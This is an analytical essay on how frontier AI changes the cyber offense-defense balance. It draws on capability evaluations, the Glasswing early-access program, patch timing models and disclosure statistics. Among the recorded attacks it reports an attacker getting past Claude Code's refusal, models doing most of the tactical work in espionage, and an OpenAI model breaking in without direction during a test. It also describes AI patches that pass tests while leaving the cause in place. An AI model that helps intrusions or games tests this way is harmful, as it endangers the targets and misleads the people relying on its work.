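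AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a network with industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Later models have done much better, as the Astra results on the institute's hardest network show.

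An unsigned wiki summary, *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, puts the cost at about £65 per attempt with Opus 4.6. Even if the true cost is several times higher, it is far less than an expert's pay for 20 hours. But Opus 4.6 never finished the network, so £65 paid for about half an attack. For a model that does finish, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If the model succeeds three times in ten, each success costs a little over three times as much as an attempt.

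The larger problem is that the simulations had no active defenders and little defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. In a real company, a failed attempt can alert the security team, which makes the next attempt less likely to work and the attacker more likely to be caught. The models also started with access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it was inside, and AISI planned tests with monitoring and live response. Converting scores like these into a value of p for a real target would be guesswork, and the National Academies note that there is no widely accepted framework for measuring AI cyber capability.

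### Novices and experts

Lower costs matter more if they enable attacks by people who could not carry them out before. Anthropic says that people without security expertise can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated flaws. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition on the training platform Hack The Box. Each of these teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges.

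About 73 percent of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5 percent, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI-assisted one. The advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty, and no AI-assisted team solved three of the hardest. AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average, but the best of them were several times faster than the best human-only teams.

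This suggests that AI gives weaker teams more success and strong teams more speed. However, each team entered only one category, and those that had already set up AI agents may have been more serious to begin with. The gap may also narrow among the top teams partly because of the scoring, since no team can score much higher than a strong human team that solves most of the 36 challenges.

A competition also differs from crime in that the platform tells a team at once whether its answer is right, while a criminal has to judge that for himself. CSIS describes tools sold to criminals for as little as $300 whose code often contains serious errors that less skilled buyers don't notice. Two families of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had the same encryption flaws because both relied on templates from the same AI tool.

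CSIS therefore expects groups in the middle to gain most, and cites the security firm CrowdStrike as sharing this view. These groups know enough to check what a model produces but have lacked the staff to work on a large scale. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* emphasizes average criminals, who could buy skills that used to be rare, while the most skilled attackers keep an edge for now. The two views differ mainly over how much checking a model's work still needs. As models get better at testing their own exploits, their work needs less checking, and more of the gain should go to people with little skill.

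### Who can pay for the computing

Withers gives a reason to expect the opposite, that AI will favor well-funded attackers. Older automated security tools needed little computing power, but the best AI results increasingly depend on running large models (inference) for a long time, which costs money. A defender has to protect every system it owns and may be unable to afford the best models for all of them, while an attacker can spend heavily on one part. If the cost of the best performance keeps rising, well-funded attackers will gain an advantage over defenders, and presumably over poorer attackers as well.

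AISI's results support the premise. Models kept making progress on The Last Ones as the institute raised their budget to 100 million tokens (the units of text by which developers measure and charge for a model's work), and the institute expected further gains from larger budgets. A state agency can easily pay for a run like OpenAI's, but most criminal gangs would have to weigh the cost carefully.

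But the price of any given result has been falling quickly, as the Linux and V8 figures show. With a good harness, cheaper models can also make up some of the difference. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes a workflow that found a way to crash the OpenBSD operating system. A person had to steer the first run, but the next investigations ran without help after improvements to the harness. So rich attackers may always be ahead, but poor attackers can now afford results that only rich ones could afford last year.

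Withers's argument is weaker for shared software. A company that runs Linux does not have to pay for its own search of the kernel, because one search by OpenAI or the maintainers can serve every user. The argument is stronger for a company's own code and network setup, which nobody else will search on its behalf.

### What attackers have done so far

Tests measure what models can do for a cooperative user, so recorded attacks better show what has changed in practice. The clearest case of a lower R is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the model did most of the tactical work. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself, although the damage is unknown. A data scientist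 quoted in AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* pointed out that people still made the key decisions. The attackers probably worked for a state, so the case is weak evidence about what ordinary criminals can do.

Other cases involve fewer people or less money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that extortionists had used coding agents inside their victims' networks. Between 2025 and 2026 a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code and ChatGPT. CSIS writes that the models sped up his work on exploits and surveyed hundreds of servers, though he directed every stage himself. Claude Code at first refused to help, a safeguard that added 40 minutes of labor before he had a live attack under way.

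North Korean operatives use AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. They alter photographs and use deepfake video in interviews, and coding assistants let one person hold three or four jobs at once. They exploit no software flaw, and the saving is entirely in R.

According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the International AI Safety Report found no reports of fully autonomous end-to-end attacks. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face without a person directing them. But that attack arose from a developer's own test and does not show that criminals can do the same.

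Broader statistics are hard to interpret. CrowdStrike reports that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2025, but that number would also rise if the same groups started using chatbots and otherwise carried on as before. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) cites a Google count of newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Defenders found and reported many of those flaws, so the count is better evidence about F than about attacks.

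The main objection to focusing on new flaws is that most criminals do not need them. CSIS reports that 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weaknesses in passwords and accounts played a part in almost 90 percent of the cases one large security firm investigated. Attackers take the cheapest way in, so if a stolen password costs $50, a fall in the price of an exploit from $15,000 to $1,300 makes no difference to them. AI also helps with cheap methods such as phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails when AI wrote them.

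CSIS made this argument in the spring of 2026 and concluded that defenders should worry more about faster versions of old attacks than about AI-made zero-days. That conclusion still fits the evidence on recorded crime, but it is less reassuring about future attacks, because attackers can combine stolen passwords with new flaws. The Linux flaws only work for someone with an account on the machine, which a stolen password provides. OpenAI now advises treating an ordinary account on an unpatched system as equivalent to root access when the attacker is well resourced.

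## The offense–defense balance and the arguments about which side gains

AI tools make both attack and defense cheaper, so cheaper attacks do not automatically favor attackers. Which side gains depends on the offense–defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending given what each side spends. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces holding it. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, the ratio is 3 to 1.

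Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change with the amount spent. In their example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it, but a wall along the whole border may stop them. The defender can therefore go from losing to winning when both sides double their budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the balance as a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. The function shows how much an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success, or how well the attacker does when both sides spend the same.

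### Why counts of flaws and attacks do not measure the balance

A count of discovered flaws does not show what either side spent or what attackers gained. By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8 percent. Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the other 21,119 are real.

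The severity ratings were even less reliable. Twenty-seven of the flaws received an entry in the public CVE catalog of vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview had rated eight of them as critical. Only one of the eight kept that rating after independent scoring and review by the software's maintainers. The maintainers of Temporal Server moved one from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. A flaw's severity often depends on how people run the software, which is hard to tell from the source code.

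Counts also depend on what maintainers decide to call a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project has been raising its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. The same flaw may therefore count as a vulnerability in the spring and as an ordinary bug by November.

Counts of attacks are also an unreliable measure of the balance. When attacks get cheaper, attackers launch more of them, so the count rises even if defenders stop a larger share. A falling count could mean that defenders are winning or that attackers have become harder to detect. Measuring the balance would require records of what both sides spent and what the attackers gained.

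### Why growing investment can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their function to zero-days. They treat everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender, and they count a flaw as usable if the attacker has found it and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender D, each at random. Any flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being new to the defender, so the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

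A × (N − D)/N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if both find all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable, but once the defender has found most of the flaws, it already knows about most of what the attacker finds. Better search tools have the same effect as more spending, so AI that makes flaws easier for everyone to find moves both sides along this curve.

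The later advantage for defenders depends on their eventually being able to cover every point of attack, and on full coverage of a point stopping attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that both conditions hold for a warship under missile attack. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can launch only so many at once before they get in each other's way. If both sides increase their fire in the same proportion, more of the attacker's missiles hit the ship. For software, the doubtful assumption is that a flaw becomes harmless once defenders know about it.

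### An illustration with imperfect repair

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A system has N flaws, and each side independently finds a share x of them. Defenders fix a share r of the flaws they find in time, meaning that users have installed the patch before an attacker uses the flaw. The attacker then holds this many usable flaws:

N × x × (1 − r × x)

N × x is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and r × x is the chance that defenders have found and fixed any one of them. If r is 1, the result matches Garfinkel and Dafoe's for equal effort. The table uses N = 1,000 and adds two variations that later paragraphs explain.

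| Share x that each side finds | r = 0.9 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9, both sides find the same flaws | r = 0.9, at most 300 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91 | 96 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.25 | 194 | 225 | 25 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 275 | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| 0.75 | 244 | 525 | 75 | 525 |
| 1 | 100 | 600 | 100 | 700 |

When defenders fix 90 percent of what they find, the attacker's stock rises to about 278 and then falls to 100. When they fix 40 percent, it keeps rising. The stock peaks at x = 1/(2r), and x cannot exceed 1, so the stock eventually falls only if r is greater than one half. Even then the decline may be small, as with r = 0.6, where the stock falls only from 417 to 400. Whether AI eventually favors defenders therefore depends on repair as much as on discovery.

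The formula also treats r as constant, although people have to check, write and install the patches. If defenders can make only 300 repairs in time, finding more flaws than that does not help them, while better tools continue to help the attacker, whose stock then rises to 700. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* describes a similar situation in practice, where patching has replaced discovery as the bottleneck.

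Curl is one project under this pressure. Stenberg writes that all its key maintainers feel overloaded and that he expects no relief for several months. On October 26, 2026, the project began handling reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, partly so that more people could help. He concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code. If they add 50 a month and each goes unfixed for two months, about 100 are unfixed at any time, even if defenders have fixed every flaw in the old code. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

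### How often two parties find the same flaw

In the illustration, a repair hurts the attacker only if he had found the same flaw, which has probability x. If each side finds 5 percent of 1,000 flaws, defenders make 45 repairs but remove only about two of the attacker's 50 flaws. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2005) makes a similar argument. As Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize it, attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching barely reduces the attackers' supply of flaws.

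Two estimates from 2017 give some support to this view. Ablon and Bogart, in a RAND study of a private stockpile of zero-days, estimated that outsiders had found about 5.7 percent of the flaws after a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent, using public bug records for browsers and other software. The estimates probably differ partly because the owners of a secret stockpile keep flaws that others have missed, while many researchers search popular browsers for rewards. Even at the higher rate, most flaws had only one known finder within a year.

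The age of some recently discovered flaws also suggests that rediscovery used to be rare. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists flaws that had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years. Anthropic says the oldest flaw Mythos Preview had found by April was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. No one had reported these flaws before, though someone may have found them and kept quiet.

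AI has probably made rediscovery more common. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained that researchers with similar AI tools kept reporting the same flaws to the kernel's private security list. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes his conclusion that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret." Because the list was private, reporters could not see what others had already sent. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that the duplicates took up time that maintainers needed for repairs.

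Different AI models also find some of the same flaws, as Cloudflare saw in its tests. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions a controlled test in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the flaws credited to Mythos Preview. But Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) states that each model finds a different share of the bugs in the same target, so it recommends switching between models.

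None of this gives a reliable rediscovery rate. When OpenAI finished its analysis, maintainers were already patching or discussing 43 percent of the Linux flaws it had found, but some of that discussion may have followed from OpenAI's own reports. It had sent hundreds, according to Help Net Security. The figure would also leave out flaws that someone else had found and kept secret.

More overlap helps defenders. In the illustration, if both sides find exactly the same half of the flaws and r is 0.9, the attacker has 50 usable flaws instead of 275. Garfinkel and Dafoe reached the same conclusion in 2019 and suggested that highly optimized tools might produce more similar results than human researchers do. But overlap also makes secrecy less useful. If an attacker can run the same model on the same code, a defender who finds a flaw cannot count on having months to repair it.

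### One flaw or several in a row

Reducing the number of usable flaws helps less if an attacker needs only one. Suppose both sides find all 1,000 flaws, and defenders have a 99 percent chance of fixing each one in time. On average, ten would remain. If each repair succeeds or fails independently, the chance of fixing them all, and so keeping this attacker out, is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

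However, Cloudflare writes that a real attack rarely uses just one bug. In one browser exploit that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had to combine four vulnerabilities to get past the protections of both the browser and the operating system.

Suppose the same 1,000 flaws are spread evenly over four layers of protection, and the attacker needs one usable flaw in each layer. At a repair rate of 99 percent, the attacker's chance of having all four is still 71 percent. At 99.9 percent, it is about 0.2 percent, compared with 63 percent for a system with a single layer. Layers therefore make high repair rates much more valuable but do little for an organization that repairs slowly. If a stolen password lets the attacker bypass one layer, his chance at the higher repair rate rises from 0.2 to about 1 percent.

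### Whether flaws run out

Defenders can gain a later advantage only if they can exhaust the supply of flaws. The best evidence that they can came from curl, where Mythos Preview's scan in May 2026 led to only one confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, explains that other AI tools had searched the code first. Over the previous eight to ten months, they had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He thought that these tools had removed the easier bugs and that new ones were slowly becoming harder to find. But this was one scan, which someone else ran for him, and he warned that curl still had flaws left to find.

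He was right about that. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 alone, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and they rejected one as completely wrong because the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

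These results suggest that curl is running out of serious flaws much faster than minor ones. Stenberg describes many recent findings as odd combinations of options that no real user would try. Minor flaws still take up maintainers' time, and an attacker can sometimes combine several of them. Whenever curl publishes fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to look for gaps in them and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

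Linux shows no sign of running out of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's system produced far more exploits in October than in July, and TechRadar reports that the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber developed only 24 of this kind. OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, though its larger budget in October may explain part of the increase.

Curl has fewer than 200,000 lines of heavily checked code, while the Linux kernel has more than 40 million. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities either project contains, so a rising count of discoveries can mean that defenders are close to finding them all or that there are many more than they thought. A fall in the severity of new discoveries, as in curl, is better evidence that defenders are making progress.

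### The case for attackers

The National Academies start from the premise that an attacker needs only one successful way in, while a defender has to protect every system at all times. Layers of defense weaken this argument because they can force the attacker to find several flaws and give defenders several chances to notice the attack. However, AI makes the layers easier to get through, since a model like Mythos Preview can combine minor bugs into one serious attack.

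The National Academies also argue that AI speeds up attack more than defense. AI can help attackers scout targets, find flaws and deceive employees faster, while defensive work such as checking alerts and installing patches is harder to speed up. This is probably the strongest argument that attackers gain, since it concerns r directly.

But some defensive work, such as Hugging Face's analysis of its intruders' logs, has become much faster. Other delays are partly a choice. A company that accepts automatic updates gets patches sooner, at the risk that one breaks something. Attackers also have slow steps, because an agent that moves too quickly through a monitored network may be detected.

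Another argument that AI favors attackers is that they can check their results more easily. An exploit either works or fails, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. A defender has to check that a patch closes every route to the flaw and leaves the rest of the program working. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under various conditions, and both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. All six flaws were complex, so the models might do better on ordinary ones. The researchers still consider AI useful for repairs when experienced engineers supervise it closely.

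Attackers lose some of this advantage with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The clinic page that showed patients other people's letters had such a bug. To find one, an attacker first has to work out what the program should forbid, which its developers already know or can decide. However, an attacker who suspects the clinic's flaw can prove it by stealing a single letter.

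Logic bugs may also become a larger share of the remaining vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The other 67 were not all logic bugs, but the figure shows that memory errors are a small share of the vulnerabilities in at least one well-tested program.

### The case for defenders

Defenders of closed products have better access to the source code than attackers do, but this advantage is shrinking as models learn to reconstruct the code. Defenders of open-source software don't have this advantage, and according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, earlier research was inconclusive on whether publishing source code helped attackers or defenders more. Defenders still know better than outsiders what their software is supposed to do.

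Developers can also give defenders new models first, as Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. One objection is that competitors can quickly end the defenders' advantage by releasing comparable models. In mid-May 2026, about a month after selected users got Mythos Preview, Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a generally available model comparable. Mythos Preview was still better at writing exploits, so some of the advantage remained.

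In the illustration, if early access has let defenders find 80 percent of the flaws while attackers have found 20 percent, and r is 0.9, attackers have 56 usable flaws. Once attackers also find 80 percent, they have 224, the same number as if both sides had received the model at the same time. Early access makes a lasting difference only if defenders use the time to fix a larger share of the flaws or to find more of them.

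Defenders also control the design of the systems they protect. They can remove features, limit what outsiders can reach, divide a network into separate parts and write code in ways that rule out whole classes of flaws. An attacker cannot undo such changes by buying a better model. Curl's developers, for example, strictly limit the size of buffers, numbers and server replies in their code. The Mythos Preview report that Stenberg received in May listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributed this partly to those limits.

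However, many organizations run software that they did not write and cannot change. The four hundred clinics in the earlier example depend on their supplier for any redesign. Protective layers are also software and have flaws of their own. Several of the bugs that Mozilla published as examples could help an attacker escape from the browser's sandbox. Mozilla found and fixed them, which shows that a well-staffed defender can repair these layers.

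### Near-term and long-term expectations

The National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term. They think it could favor defenders in the long term if sustained investment and coordination lead to continuous AI-driven defense and better-designed systems. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them, and practices improved only after major incidents.

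Guo and colleagues made a similar forecast in 2025. Part of their evidence was that AI had so far helped attackers more and that defenders rarely used it to sort and repair flaws. That is no longer true of the best-equipped defenders, such as Mozilla and Cloudflare, though attackers have also made progress since. Garfinkel and Dafoe were less certain about the near term. They thought finding more flaws would help attackers at first, but that the two sides might also find more of the same flaws, which could offset this. Stenberg doubts that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as its publicity suggested, but warns that projects that don't use AI to search their code give attackers time to find the flaws first.

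The forecasts of an early advantage for attackers and a later one for defenders fit the curve that Garfinkel and Dafoe derived. But the curve doesn't show when the shift will happen, and the shift depends on flaws being repaired. Different systems can be at different points on the curve at once. A browser whose maker has the staff to fix hundreds of flaws, and whose users get updates automatically, may already be past the peak of the attackers' advantage. A clinic with nobody to install patches repairs few flaws, so better search tools on both sides mostly help the attacker.

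## Early access for defenders and the time it takes to patch

When developers restrict access to a new model, they give it only to vetted defenders, who find and fix what vulnerabilities they can before attackers have an equally capable one. The aim is for defenders to get past the peak of the attackers' advantage before attackers start searching. This head start helps only if the fixes reach users in time.

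### Who gets in and what they may do

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, received Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organizations at launch, IBM joined in May, and Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries in June (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Anthropic offered participants free use of the model and pledged $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

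Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. Independent researchers who earn bug bounties, the rewards vendors pay for valid bug reports, did not get Mythos Preview either. Partners got a version with fewer filters than Anthropic's public models, so the main safeguards were the choice of partners and the terms of use.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted users more freedom for security work. Daybreak limits exploit validation and the specially trained cyber models to its Red tier.

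OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a third program, which the company started in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. Open-source maintainers apply to join, and the first projects included curl, Python and Go. Accepted maintainers receive ChatGPT Pro, API credits and, under certain conditions, a code-scanning tool. Trail of Bits engineers search the code with OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. They reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before a maintainer sees it. They also write patches, but the maintainers decide which ones to accept.

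### Why time decides: an illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a patch is ready on the first day of the head start, and owners then fix half of the remaining open systems every h months. After t months, the share still open is:

0.5^(t/h)

| Time to fix half of the open systems (h) | Open after 4 months | Open after 5 months | Open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
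| 1 month | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 56% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 75% | 67% |

If the four hundred clinics patch at the fastest of these rates, about 12 will still be unpatched when a five-month head start ends. At h = 6, about 224 will be. Patching faster would help those slower clinics much more than two more months of head start would.

The formula is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes every owner eventually patches. If a tenth of the systems never get the update, about 13 percent are still open after five months, even when h is 1 for the rest.

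### How quickly attackers use a disclosed flaw

The head start helps defenders only while a flaw is secret. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it with weaker models or by hand. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites figures from the website Zero Day Clock that put the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation at 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. These averages probably exaggerate the drop, because flaws disclosed this spring can so far have only short delays in the data, while attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws disclosed in 2018.

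Mosk followed vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October. Among those that attackers exploited, the median delay from publication to the first evidence of an attack was zero days for the Glasswing firms' products, six days for those of 26 other large firms outside China, and 17 days for those of the thousands of remaining vendors outside China, large and small. Owners of widely used products therefore often have no time to patch, because attackers are already using the flaw when the vendor discloses it.

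Attackers can also exploit flaws that defenders find with AI. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

### How quickly patches arrive

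Vendors need part of the head start to produce a patch. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. Mosk found that before the Glasswing firms had Mythos Preview, they fixed only 28 percent of the flaws reported to them this way within 90 days. If a patch takes three months of a five-month head start, the clinics have two months left to install it. A quarter of the clinics would then still be unpatched at h = 1, and 79 percent at h = 6.

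The next stage can be very fast. Debian, Ubuntu and other Linux distributions, which package software for users, shipped fixes for the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities a median of one day after publication, though users still have to install the fixes.

Installation is slowest in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids and water plants. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations in which only 15 percent applied patches at least once a month. Almost half named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle, and about as many feared downtime. If patches are published at random times, an operator that patches once a year installs them six months after publication on average, so h = 6 is realistic for some of these systems.

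Other devices never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), criticized organizations for keeping such systems running "for just one more year" to save money, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports. Finding a flaw early may still help owners decide which of these devices to disconnect or replace.

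### The load on maintainers

Volunteers write many of the patches for open-source software, and AI tools increase the number of reports they receive but not the hours they have to handle them. Trail of Bits assigned full-time engineers to 19 projects. In the first weeks, they identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted, according to OpenAI. Many of the other issues were still going through disclosure, so the gap between issues found and patches accepted is only a rough measure of the backlog. But even though these projects had far more help than most, fixing issues still took longer than finding them.

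IAPS points out that most of Glasswing's launch partners are large commercial companies and that nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the support reaches open-source maintainers. Mythos Preview also costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. Independent researchers are unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for vulnerabilities in a project that pays little or nothing for reports.

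Early discovery helps most when the developer can fix the flaw quickly and users get updates automatically. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of their being introduced into the code. Two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. OpenAI writes that this led five of the six registered Firefox entrants to withdraw. If so, several teams had probably been relying on the same flaw.

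### What changed at the Glasswing firms

The best evidence on whether early access works is Mosk's study of public vulnerability records. He compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese firms could not join Glasswing at any point, and they make many similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. They also had their own AI tools, so the study measures the benefit of Mythos Preview over weaker models.

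The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed from its own level before the launch. Chinese firms disclose far fewer vulnerabilities than the Glasswing firms, but that doesn't matter as long as both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the program. Before the launch, the trends did not differ significantly, and a test with a pretend launch one year earlier found no effect.

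Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120 percent, or 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150 percent, so the increase was not mainly trivial bugs. The Glasswing firms fixed vulnerabilities reported by the Zero Day Initiative as quickly as before.

That last result covers only publicly disclosed flaws. Anthropic said that its partners found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month, while the estimated increase in disclosures was about 470 a month across all 13 firms. The measures of repair speed may therefore miss a large backlog.

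#### Whether Mythos Preview caused the rise

Compared with the 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40 percent, which looks like a much weaker result. However, this comparison ends in May, before the program expanded, and the difference from the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. Some of the 26 firms may have been among the organizations that Anthropic admitted in April without naming, which would also make the effect look smaller than it was.

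The growth after May is harder to attribute to Mythos Preview, because newer models and programs had arrived by then. Epoch AI notes that spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time because of Glasswing's free credits and OpenAI's Daybreak. Mosk's design cannot separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget, more staff time or more attention from management.

Judging by who found the flaws, early access explains only part of the rise in published vulnerabilities. The average Glasswing firm published about four internally discovered vulnerabilities a month before it had access and 32 afterward. Internal discoveries accounted for about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if uncredited findings in the vendors' own advisories also count as internal. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited findings in 2024. Outsiders did not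 have Mythos Preview, so publicly available AI tools may explain much of that increase.

#### What happened to attacks

The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4 percent. But the number that attackers exploited within three months of publication did not change measurably relative to the 26 large firms. It was about 6.5 a month both before and after the launch.

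The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because the total number disclosed grew. If attackers use six of 400 disclosed flaws one month and six of 800 the next, the share halves while the danger to users stays the same. The result is somewhat reassuring because there is no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but it does not show that early access prevented attacks.

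These estimates are also based on few cases. In the main comparison, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities and eight of the Chinese firms' within three months. The fall over three months relative to Chinese firms was not statistically significant. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms but not a moderate rise or fall, and Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established."

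If early access prevents attacks, the number of zero-days attackers use should eventually fall. That number hadn't changed by September, but attackers had probably developed many of those exploits before April. The records also don't show whether users installed the patches, so we can't tell from them how much safer users became.

#### Where outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who found at least one vulnerability in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch than researchers without that specialty. They were as likely as before to be active, and they reported about two and a half times as many vulnerabilities in the code of other vendors outside China. Companies without Mythos Preview may therefore have gained some of the researchers that the Glasswing firms lost.

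The effect is small in absolute terms, about one fewer report per researcher every two years among the 981 who had done most of their work on Glasswing code. Part of it may reflect a decline that had already started in 2025.

### More vulnerabilities across the industry

Disclosures have also risen outside the Glasswing firms, and Google's monthly count doubled between January and August. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed this year, according to Help Net Security. But they exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025.

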